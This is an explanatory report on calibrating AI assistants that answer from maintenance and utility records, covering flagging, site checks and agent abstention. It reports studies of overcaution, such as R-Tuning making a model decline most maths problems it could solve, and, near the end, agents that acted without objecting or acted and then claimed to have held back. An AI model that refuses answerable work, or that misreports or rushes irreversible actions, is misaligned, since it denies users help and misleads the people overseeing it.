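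The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each require two supporting paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. This is the nearest published equivalent of training on truncated records. With an ordinary reward for right answers, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. Adding the Brier term reduced the gap to 3 points and barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.1%.

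When a map comes with no other evidence, the natural way to use site labels is to train the model to estimate the probability that the map is right. The label is 1 if a crew finds that the map is right and 0 if it is wrong. Identical maps can then have different labels without contradiction, because together the labels move the estimate towards the true rate. The owner can also change the threshold for a flag later without retraining. But the labels have to come from a representative sample, or the model will learn the error rate of the places where crews chose to dig.

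### Training that causes needless refusals

A model trained to refuse may start refusing questions it could answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-7B. They first identified which questions the model could answer from memory, then asked each question again with ten irrelevant documents, and once more with one helpful document among nine irrelevant ones.

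Besides R-Tuning, the researchers tried fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. In one version, all the documents were irrelevant, and the model was trained to reply "I don't know" unless it already knew the answer. A mixed version added examples with a helpful document among the irrelevant ones, and for these the model was trained to give the answer.

| Training | Irrelevant documents: refused questions it could answer | Irrelevant documents: refused questions it couldn't | One helpful document: right answers |
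|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 25.7% | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 65.1% | 79% |
| With irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 54.1% | 64% |
| Mixed | 2.0% | 8.6% | 83% |

R-Tuning roughly doubled refusals, but the model refused questions it could answer about as often as those it couldn't. Only the version trained with irrelevant documents was clearly more likely to refuse the questions it couldn't answer.

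That version refused 23% of all questions even though one of the ten documents contained the answer. Its reported overall accuracy was 78.7%, but that figure counts refusals as correct when the model couldn't answer the question from memory. It gave the right answer to only 64% of questions. Adding the mixed examples brought this back up to 83% and nearly eliminated refusals.

The first column matters little for the gas main, because a model that gets ten irrelevant drawings doesn't know where the pipe is and should say so. The last column is the worrying one, since an assistant that searches an owner's files will often find one good map among several useless drawings.

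A tester can measure the problem by running each good record alone, then with nine unrelated ones, and counting the flags that appear only in the second run. The harmless extra in the matched set trains the model not to raise these flags. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tried a remedy outside the model. Their system compares how consistent the model's answers are with and without the documents, and ignores the documents if the model seems able to answer without them. For the version trained with irrelevant documents, this cut needless refusals to 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for a simple confidence cut-off. It can't help with a question about a pipe, because the assistant has nothing to answer from if it ignores the documents.

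### Learning the wrong cue

Artificial faults tend to leave traces. If a program makes truncated maps by cutting off the right-hand edge, the model can learn to flag ragged edges instead of missing distances. In the matched set above, a model could get most of the answers right by flagging any prompt that contains two drawings and no recent report.

A model can also learn to favor replies by their length. In the first version of the KnowPO pairs, the preferred replies were often longer than the rejected ones. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Baichuan2 on pairs like that, it adopted the document's answer only 54% of the time, compared with 81% after they rewrote the replies to similar lengths. The model had partly learned to write long replies, which happened to be the ones that set the document aside. The same could easily happen with records, because a flagged reply is naturally longer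 than a plain one. It helps to include both pairs that prefer the flagged reply and pairs that prefer the plain one, so that the longer reply is wrong about half the time.

A quick way to check the examples is to train a very simple program on only the number of documents, their dates and their lengths. If the program can predict which examples need a flag, the model can too, and the developer should rebuild the set.

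After training, the tester can check whether the model detects missing information or only signs of damage, such as a map's ragged edge. The model should flag a map with a clean edge and no distance, but not one with a ragged edge and its distance restored. It also helps to test on faults that someone else made by a different method, such as the damaged sources in RefusalBench, and on as many real stale records as the owner can find. During training, the developer can create each fault in several ways and apply the same damage to harmless parts of good records, for instance by cutting off a map's legend but leaving its measurements alone.

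### Losing the skill on other records

Training a model on one kind of question may not help it with another, and can even remove a skill it had. Zhou, Jin and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test unrelated to dates. The supplied text did not contain the answer to 1,531 of them.

| Model | Caught, out of 1,531 | Wrongly declined, out of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
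| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| The same, after imitation on the easier time questions | 1,052 | 665 |
| The same, after rewards on the easier time questions | 11 | 4 |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 193 | 19 |
| The same, after imitation on the easier time questions | 1,062 | 330 |

The untrained small model declined 77% of questions, so its 1,266 catches were little evidence of skill. Imitation kept most of those catches and reduced needless refusals, but after reward training the small model almost never declined. The larger model caught far more after imitation than before, so part of the skill did transfer. The researchers didn't report reward training for the larger model, so their results don't show whether it would lose the skill too.

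R-Tuning made the model decline too many questions when Wei and colleagues tried their version of it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 83% of the problems before training, but afterwards it declined 91% and solved 2.4%. A model trained with TruthRL on the same factual questions declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Training a model to report its confidence honestly also worked less well on unfamiliar questions. For the model that Damani and colleagues trained, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points on the kind of question it had practised and 21 points on six other sets. That was still much smaller than the 46-point gap that ordinary rewards produced on those six sets.

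Training on varied material seems to help. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained a model on a mix of five kinds of task, and it ranked its right answers above its wrong ones more reliably than an ordinarily fine-tuned model, even on a sixth task it wasn't trained on. Training data for an owner's files should therefore include manuals, equipment lists and meeting minutes as well as maps, preferably from several owners. It should also include plenty of ordinary questions that need no flag.

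To find out whether the skill transfers, the developer has to leave one whole kind of record out of training and then test the model on it. If a model trained on maps and manuals flags a moved kerb but misses that a later decision in meeting minutes replaced an earlier one, it has learned to flag problems only in maps and manuals. The developer should also run the same test on the model before training, because otherwise nobody would notice if training had removed a skill the model already had.

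## Deciding when to answer, when to flag and when to check the site

A trained assistant still needs a rule for deciding whether to give a record's answer plainly, give it with a flag, or advise a site check before anyone acts. The best choice depends on how likely the record is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much work a check would take. The first is the hardest to estimate, because the confidence figures that language models produce mostly measure something else.

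### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to estimate whether a model's answer will be right is to ask the model how sure it is. A developer can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. A third way is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The probe uses those numbers to predict whether the answer will be right.

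Asking a model to state its confidence takes almost no extra compute, but small models' figures are often useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and chose whether to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of two for a wrong one. The correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but chose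 to pass in 27% of those cases. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below 67%.

Stated confidence works much better for some models than for others. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it was the best or second-best method on every dataset for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but it did not consistently beat random numbers for Qwen3-8B.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the three methods on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. They used the Brier score, which has three parts:

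Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the overall share of right answers. Resolution measures how well the method separates answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Higher resolution lowers the score, which is an improvement. A method that stated 28% for every question would score 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.20.

| Method | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Resolution | Brier score |
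|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 3.3 points | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 3.4 points | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 6.8 points | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the smallest gap mainly because, after calibration, it stayed close to 28% for most questions, as if a forecaster gave the yearly average every morning. Agreement was less well calibrated but had twice the resolution, which matters more to someone choosing which maps to check.

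The probes in this test predicted whether the model's ten answers would disagree, not whether they were right. In 12 of the 24 cases where a probe worked, a simple program that used only the question's words did at least as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where it became useful. A developer who trains a probe on site records should therefore compare it with a simple model that uses only each record's age and type.

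Forecasting is closer to the contractor's problem, because the right answer isn't in any document the model has. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's predictions came true 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% when it was 75%. A probe on the same model was no better at ranking the predictions, but it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.3 points to 4.4.

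Agreement is the most expensive of the three methods, since ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. It can also seem more reliable than it is if all the answers come from the same afternoon. Early in his pilot, Mohammadi used the model's least random setting. On one question, nine of ten runs agreed, but when he tried it three more times the following week, the model reversed its answer every time.

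Training can improve these figures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a version that averages the stated confidence of the answers that agree. Calibration training reduced its average gap from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

### Being sure of the map and being sure of the pipe

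If the contractor asks ten times how far the main is from the kerb, the assistant will probably answer "1.5 metres" ten times, because that is the figure on the 1987 map. The agreement shows that the model can read the map. Whether the pipe is there is a separate matter, and the answer is right about the site only if both hold:

P(answer matches the site) ≈ P(model reads the record correctly) × P(record matches the site)

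Suppose the model reads such maps correctly 98% of the time, and the maps are as accurate as the South Dakota highway records, where 32% of the compared footage lay within 2 feet of the surveyed position. Its answer would then have a 0.98 × 0.32 ≈ 31% chance of being within 2 feet. If the model stated 98% confidence, it would look perfectly calibrated to a tester who marked its answers against the maps, even though a crew that dug 100 trial holes would find only about 31 of the mains within 2 feet of where the model put them.

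Published calibration results mostly concern the first factor. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that models were extremely well calibrated when one of ten documents contained the answer, and worse when none did. In that test, the helpful document was always correct. Ahmed and colleagues found that models almost always followed current documents, but the same habit led them to repeat outdated ones.

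A model can stay confident even when its documents contradict each other. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on questions with passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was above 40 points. They then gave two of the models a correct passage, alone or with two others. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer made calibration much worse, because the models stayed about as confident as before. Adding irrelevant passages made them more confident. An assistant could become more confident about the gas main because the search also returned drawings of two other streets.

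Liu and colleagues trained models to evaluate the passages before stating a confidence level, which improved calibration. But when passages conflict, their rule is to fall back on what the model learned in training, which does not include the location of this main.

The second factor has to come from site checks. An owner can estimate it with a statistical model like Flint's, or with the survival formula if replacement rates are known. A developer can also train the language model or a probe on site results instead of an answer key. The rest of this section uses p for the chance that the record matches the site, and treats the model's reading errors as small enough to ignore.

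### When a site check pays

Let L be the average loss from acting on a wrong record and C the cost of a check. Acting without a check costs (1 − p) × L on average. Checking costs C and, if the check is reliable, avoids the loss. A check therefore pays when

(1 − p) × L > C

or, rearranged, when p < 1 − C/L.

The available prices for the contractor's trench are American. Law Insider's *Common use of SUBSURFACE UTILITY ENGINEERING Clause in Contracts* quotes a Williamson County contract that charges $1,315 for a test hole up to 5 feet deep, with traffic control and cutting through pavement as extras. Water Online's *New Report* (2026) gives the Common Ground Alliance's estimate of $83.2 billion for 668,999 modelled strikes in 2025, or about $124,000 each. This includes road closures, lost business and injuries. Repairing the line accounts for only 5.9%, or about $7,300. The estimate covers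 every kind of utility and assumes that many strikes go unreported. S&P Global (2026) gives $36.8 billion for gas lines but not the number of gas strikes, so a separate average for gas can't be calculated from it.

If every wrong map led to a strike, the expected loss at p = 0.32 would be 0.68 × $124,000 ≈ $84,000, or 64 times the price of the hole.

Most wrong maps don't lead to a strike, though, because the digger has to dig where the pipe actually is. Assume the trench is 0.6 metres wide and its centre is one metre from the mapped main. In South Dakota, about 47% of the footage was between 2 and 20 feet from its mapped position. If those errors are spread evenly over that range on both sides, the chance that the main lies inside the trench is about 2.6%, and the expected loss is 0.026 × $124,000 ≈ $3,200. That is still more than the hole costs, but only by a factor of about two and a half.

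In the formula, L is now $3,200 / 0.68 ≈ $4,700, and the threshold is p = 1 − 1,315/4,700 ≈ 0.72. If a crew had traced the main recently and p were 0.95, the expected loss would be about $235, and the hole would not be worth its price. The even spread probably understates the danger at p = 0.32, since small errors are usually more common than large ones. But one hole shows the main's position at only one point. The same contract charges $1.76 a foot for tracing lines, with a minimum of 1,000 feet, so the minimum charge of $1,760 would cover much of the street.

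The result depends heavily on whose losses count. GoGeomatics' *Cost of underground utility damage represents a major drag on national economies* reports British research that put the direct cost of a gas strike at £485 in 2016. A contractor who expected to pay only that would put the expected loss at about £13 and would never dig a trial hole. Residents and businesses on the street would bear most of the remaining cost, so the assistant's owner should include their losses in L.

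The decision also depends on what else will happen before the digger arrives. The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission's *Excavation Damages* reports 427 strikes on gas distribution lines in 2023, from 103,826 excavation tickets. It attributes 81 of them to poor locating, or one for every 1,280 tickets. At $124,000 per strike, that is about $97 per ticket, far less than the cost of a test hole. Many of those tickets were for digging nowhere near a gas main, so $97 is too low for a trench one metre from a main. Still, the figure suggests that the assistant should first advise having a locator mark the line, then apply the rule again with the new value of p.

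An average can also hide a disaster like the one in Youngstown. If the law or the gas company requires a trial hole, the contractor should dig it regardless of the formula's result.

### When a flag is enough

A flag costs a little of the reader's time and attention, F, and prevents some share r of the loss. The three actions then have these expected costs:

- A plain answer costs (1 − p) × L.
- An answer with a flag costs F + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L.
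- A check costs C.

Suppose a building manager asks who made a pump so that she can phone the right supplier for a rough quote. The entry is ten years old, and the survival formula gives it a 51% chance of still being true. The other figures are assumptions. A wasted call costs $15, and a visit to the plant room costs $60. A flag costs 50 cents of reading time and prevents half the loss, since she may remember that the pump was replaced once she sees the date. The table compares this question with two variations.

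| Situation | Plain answer | Answer with a flag | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoning for a quote, p = 0.51 | $7.35 | **$4.18** | $60 |
| Phoning for a quote, p = 0.98 | **$0.30** | $0.65 | $60 |
| Ordering a $4,000 pump that can't go back, p = 0.51 | $1,960 | $980 | **$60** |

The first and third rows use the same entry with the same probability, but the best action differs, so an assistant can't choose what to do from the record alone. If the manager hasn't said why she wants to know, the assistant can give the flagged answer and add that someone should read the nameplate before she orders anything.

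The second row shows why flagging too often is harmful. If F were zero, a flag would never do worse than a plain answer, so the assistant should flag everything. F is also likely to rise with the number of flags.

### Choosing which questions to answer

If an owner can't judge how serious every mistake would be, a simpler approach is selective answering, in which the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the risk-coverage curve, a tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, calculates the risk and coverage at each possible cut-off, and plots risk against coverage.

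For example, suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about mapped pipes, and site checks find 24 answers wrong. If two of the 50 most confident answers are wrong, the risk is 4% at 50% coverage. If ten of the 80 most confident are wrong, the risk is 12.5% at 80% coverage. The owner can then choose which combination of risk and coverage to accept. If the confidence scores were unrelated to whether answers were right, the risk would be about 24% at any coverage.

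Joren and colleagues used two inputs to decide which answers to hold back. One was the model's own rating of its answer. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether they were right. For commercial models, where so many queries would cost too much, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. The other input was a yes-or-no label from a smaller model, showing whether the supplied text was sufficient. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into a probability, combined them:

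P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient)))

The regression learns a, b and c from answers already marked right or wrong. The system abstains if P(wrong) is above the chosen threshold.

On one set of questions, adding the sufficiency label raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B's answers by over 10% at the strictest settings, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by over 5% at around 70% coverage. The label made no difference for Gemma on a harder set, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time and the regression gave the label a weight of zero.

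Two changes would make this method suit records better. The smaller model read long texts in pieces and counted the whole text as sufficient if any piece was. If the 1987 map and the 2009 water works drawing fell in different pieces, each would look sufficient alone, and the system would miss the conflict between them. A developer should check for conflicts across all the documents together. The regression also needs a third input, the chance that the record matches the site, because text can be sufficient and still wrong. The marks used to train it should then come from site checks.

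A risk-coverage curve also counts every mistake equally, whether the assistant names the wrong pump maker or the wrong gas main. This can make a dangerous assistant look acceptable, so an owner should draw separate curves for high-stakes and low-stakes questions.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any model, however badly calibrated. Suppose a gas company has dug up 99 mains and measured how far each was from its mapped position. To get a margin that will cover the next main with at least 90% probability, it sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

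⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where n is the number of checked mains, α is the accepted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th error is 4.2 metres, the assistant can report that the main is within 4.2 metres of its mapped position. The reasoning is simple. If the next main is just another draw from the same pool, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. At least nine checked mains are necessary for a 90% guarantee, and with exactly nine the margin is the largest error among them.

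A guaranteed margin of error can be correct but too wide to be useful. In South Dakota, 21% of the compared footage was off by more than 20 feet, so a 90% margin for similar records would exceed 6 metres on either side, which wouldn't help a contractor who has one metre to spare.

The same thing happens with written answers. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that splits a reply into separate claims, scores how well the source supports each one, and deletes those below a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is correct. An empty reply counts as correct because it contains no false claims, and at strict settings many replies were empty. The scoring also assumes that the source is right, so "1.5 metres from the kerb" would easily pass the filter.

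The guarantee holds only on average over all records. If recent maps make up four-fifths of the collection, a 90% success rate could consist of 97.5% on those maps and 60% on the old ones. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the next case comes from the same pool as the calibration cases. An owner who sets the margin on one building and uses it on another has no reason to expect that assumption to hold.

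Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured the effect with multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They set a threshold on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 models. The method was supposed to return a set of options that contained the right one 90% of the time. Every model fell well below that rate on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half. The researchers then gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new subject. This raised the typical success rate for every model but also made the sets of options somewhat larger. The weighting needs a batch of questions from the new subject but not their answers.

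Reweighting will help with buildings only if records that look alike have similar error rates. If two contractors used the same drawing template, one carefully and the other carelessly, their drawings would look alike and the method would treat them as equally reliable.

Chen and colleagues found similar failures when the calibration claims came from a different language model than the test claims, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also pushed the results well below the target. Adding as many false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but the filter removed every claim from many more replies because its scores didn't separate the false claims from the true ones. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that a stricter threshold can't make up for an unreliable score, and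 that a change in the data requires new calibration. Calibrating for a new building therefore requires new site checks.

### What to put in a flag

A flag should tell the reader what the record shows, how old it is and how somebody established it, why it may be wrong, and what would settle the matter. A poor flag for the contractor's trench would read:

> The gas main is 1.5 metres from the kerb. Records may be inaccurate or out of date, so its position should always be verified before digging.

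Like Cadent's printed notice, it fits every pipe equally well. A better version would read:

> The 1987 gas map puts the main 1.5 metres from the kerb. That position comes only from records (quality level D), and nobody has checked it on site. A 2014 council drawing shows the kerb moving back by a metre, which would put the main under your trench. The map doesn't show the main's depth. A crew should trace the main, then dig a trial hole by hand where the traced line comes closest to the trench.

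The good version gives the distance and immediately says it comes from the map, so the contractor can't easily mistake it for a measurement. It also names a check that answers both open questions. According to FHWA, the American highway agency, a test hole gives a line's exact horizontal and vertical position, along with its size, material and condition, while tracing from the surface gives only an approximate horizontal position.

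No published study appears to have tested which parts of a flag change what people do. The closest evidence is Mohammadi's finding that models tend to drop qualifiers such as "many" and "most". In a flag, the words most likely to be dropped are "would put" and "from records only". If the assistant shortened the warning to "the main is under your trench", it would replace one unverified position with another. The contractor might then move the trench a metre towards the kerb, onto the spot where the 1987 map shows the pipe.

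Mohammadi's scoring rules also count "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" and "the depth is unknown, but probably 750 millimetres" as claims, because a hedge doesn't cancel what follows it.

A flag can be much shorter when the stakes are low. For the pump, one sentence after the maker's name would be enough: "This entry is from 2016 and nobody has confirmed it since, so I'd read the nameplate before ordering parts."

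## Checking a trained system against the physical site

An owner can't tell from scores on other collections how well a trained assistant and its flagging rule work on their own records, because the share of wrong records and the causes of the errors vary so much between owners. To find out, the owner has to draw a sample of records, have the system answer questions about them, and send somebody to look at the equipment.

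### Designing the trial

Suppose a university wants to test an assistant on its plant room records. Staff first decide what counts as a wrong record, since a wrong model number matters but a 10-centimetre error in a pump's position probably doesn't. They then draw records at random from the whole register, which avoids verification bias, and write a question about each one, such as who made the pump. The assistant answers from the files as they stand that day, and staff store its replies. An inspector then visits each item with a list that leaves out the answers and flags, because she might look harder at a pump if she knew the assistant had flagged its record.

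Whoever checks the site has to visit unflagged items as well as flagged ones, or the trial can't show how many wrong records the system missed. Models that haven't been trained to flag problems miss a lot. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. When a question left out what it referred to, only 5.7% of the models' attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap.

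Some items will be hard to inspect. Ensafi, Thabet and colleagues (2021), in *Field Testing of Mixed Reality (MR) Technologies for Quality Control*, took five facilities staff into a university mechanical room with a headset that laid the as-built model over the real equipment. It worked well enough for checking the model's shapes and data, but users had trouble seeing anything high up, dark or badly lit, and the researchers had concerns about wearing it for more than 20–25 minutes. The headset was first-generation, but some of these problems also affect an inspector using a torch and a ladder. Staff should report the items the inspector couldn't check instead of replacing them with easier ones, because equipment that is hard to reach may also have worse records. If she uses a headset, she should read the nameplate before turning on the overlay, so that the recorded value doesn't influence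 her.

### Reading the results

Suppose the trial covers 1,000 records, of which 300 turn out to be wrong, and the system flags 80% of the wrong records and 20% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong records | Correct records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 flags, 240 (63%) were justified. Of the 620 unflagged records, 60 (9.7%) were wrong.

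The 9.7% matters most to someone about to do something expensive or dangerous. It is much lower than the 30% for the whole register, but still too high to order the nonreturnable $4,000 pump without checking. The expected loss is 0.097 × $4,000 ≈ $390, so a $60 visit to the plant room is worthwhile even though the system raised no flag.

For a records manager cleaning up the register, the relevant figure is the 63% of flagged items that had errors. Visiting the 380 flagged items finds 240 errors, whereas visiting 380 at random would find about 114. For staff who use the assistant all day for small questions, the 140 needless flags may matter most. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure, because the system treated 800 of the 1,000 records correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would have treated 700 correctly.

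As with the detector for outdated software comments, the 63% and the 9.7% depend on how many records are wrong. In a newer building where only 50 of 1,000 records are wrong, the same system would flag 40 of those and 190 correct ones. Only 17% of its flags would be justified, and 10 of the 770 unflagged records (1.3%) would be wrong. Staff there would find the system far more annoying, even though it is no better or worse than before.

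The inspector's notes should also show whether each flag gave the right reason. If a flag warns that somebody may have replaced the pump, but she finds the original pump and a wrong flow rate on file, the flag was right only by luck. The check it suggested might not have uncovered the error.

### How many records to check

An owner who hopes the system misses almost nothing needs a surprisingly large sample to show it. Let p be the share of unflagged records that are wrong. The chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 checks gives

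(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If the inspector finds no errors in 300 unflagged records, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged records are wrong. For other sample sizes, the limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of records checked, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

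The system in the table would fail by a wide margin. The inspector would expect to find about 29 errors in 300 unflagged records, which would put the true error rate between about 7% and 14%. A smaller sample is enough to reject a system this poor, because 30 checks would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Checking 300 plant rooms at $60 a visit costs $18,000. Digging 300 test holes at $1,315 each would cost almost $400,000, so a gas company would probably have to accept a looser limit or spread the checks over several years. It can add results from holes that crews dig for other reasons, but it should report them separately because crews don't choose where to dig at random.

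The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. If all 300 come from one building whose contractor kept unusually careful records, they show little about the other buildings. Checking a few records from each of many buildings is better than inspecting one building thoroughly.

### What people do with a flag

A justified flag prevents a mistake only if somebody acts on it, and people's own accounts don't reliably predict whether they will. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a study in which 38% of participants said they always verified what a language model told them, and another 51% said they did so selectively.

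In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and put source links and a search box beside each answer. Without any display of the model's uncertainty, participants had an estimated 56% chance of clicking a link and a 34% chance of searching the web. Showing a separate uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning lowered these to 32% and 25%. The researchers suggest that participants used the scores to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. None of the displays significantly changed how often participants were right.

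People can therefore rely on a detailed display of confidence instead of making the check it was meant to prompt. This is a good reason to use a flag that instructs the manager to read the nameplate, rather than one that shows her a diagram of scores, although the experiment didn't test such an instruction.

Where the warnings appear also matters a great deal. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people judged recorded moves in a puzzle. A person had described a piece, and an AI model that could see all 24 pieces had picked one. In the conditions below, participants couldn't see the pick and had to decide from the model's message whether to accept it.

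| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description and well-aimed hedges | 74% | 36% |
| With the description and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The researchers produced the well-aimed hedges by adding an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. No real system could do this, because it would have to know which moves were wrong. Compared with the description alone, these hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and of right moves by only 5. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty cut acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by 19. On the moves used in the study, the model's uncertainty distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance.

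The description helped even without a hedge, presumably because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. Similarly, an assistant that states the pump's make, model and the date of the entry gives a technician a chance to notice a mistake the system missed. However, accepting a wrong move had no consequences for the participants, so people digging near a gas main may well behave differently.

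General warnings seem to be much less effective. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people use AI advice and found that notices saying the system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Providing sources also helped, probably because it makes checking easier. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels warning that a chatbot was sycophantic made people think it less objective but had limited effect on how much they followed its advice.

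Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, had 45 frequent chatbot users try a browser tool that flagged problems such as overconfidence during their ordinary conversations. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, but their behaviour didn't clearly change. So even if staff praised the flags in a survey, that wouldn't show that a flag had led anyone to visit a plant room.

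#### False alarms

Hospital staff can start to ignore warnings when most of them are false. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and sometimes deliberately switched them off. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites false alert rates of 86–99% for clinical monitoring systems. In the worked example, 37% of the flags are false in the first set of records and 83% in the newer building, just below the hospital range.

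Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, note that many studies found lower response rates after false alarms, but that in some driving simulators, warnings with a false alarm rate above 20% still made people brake sooner. A needless trip to a plant room takes much longer than needless braking, so staff will probably tolerate fewer false flags.

This can make a less sensitive system the better choice. Suppose staff follow up only 30% of the 380 flags in the table because so many are false. They would catch 0.3 × 240 = 72 of the 300 wrong records. A less sensitive system might flag 60% of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones, giving 180 + 35 = 215 flags, 84% of them justified. If staff follow up 80% of those, they would catch 0.8 × 180 = 144 wrong records, twice as many.

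The follow-up rates here are assumptions, but an owner can measure the real ones by logging whether staff did the check listed in each flag. Comparing the first month with the sixth would show whether people are losing patience. The owner could also randomly assign some staff to the stricter setting and compare how many wrong records each group catches.

### Systems that order parts and issue permits

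Some assistants can also act on a record, for instance by ordering a part or issuing a permit to dig. A manager who reads an answer flagged as doubtful can still check it, but the warning comes too late if the system has already placed the order.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such systems, called agents, recognise when not to act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other differs by one change that makes going ahead a mistake, such as a missing detail or a failed tool. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing earns zero.

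The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but held back on only 59% of those they shouldn't have. In some model families, newer versions were better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. These results give some reason to doubt that general progress will solve the problem, although developers have since released stronger models.

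Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28% of pairs correct. In one task, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024, while the official register listed 2025. This is similar to a manual and a work order that name different pumps. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of failures happened after the agent had received the information that should have made it stop.

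The ways in which agents failed would cause different problems for a building owner:

- In 20% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it went ahead without objecting. It would order the wrong pump.
- In 18%, it took no action but didn't explain why. A manager might wait weeks for a pump that nobody had ordered.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back. The manager would believe that there was no order to cancel.

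Agents also acted in the wrong order. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A maintenance agent could similarly cancel a pump's service contract before finding a record that lists the pump as still running. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang distinguish agents that stop in time from those that stop late or never. Stopping late wastes a few searches if the agent has only read files, but doesn't help once it has cancelled the contract.

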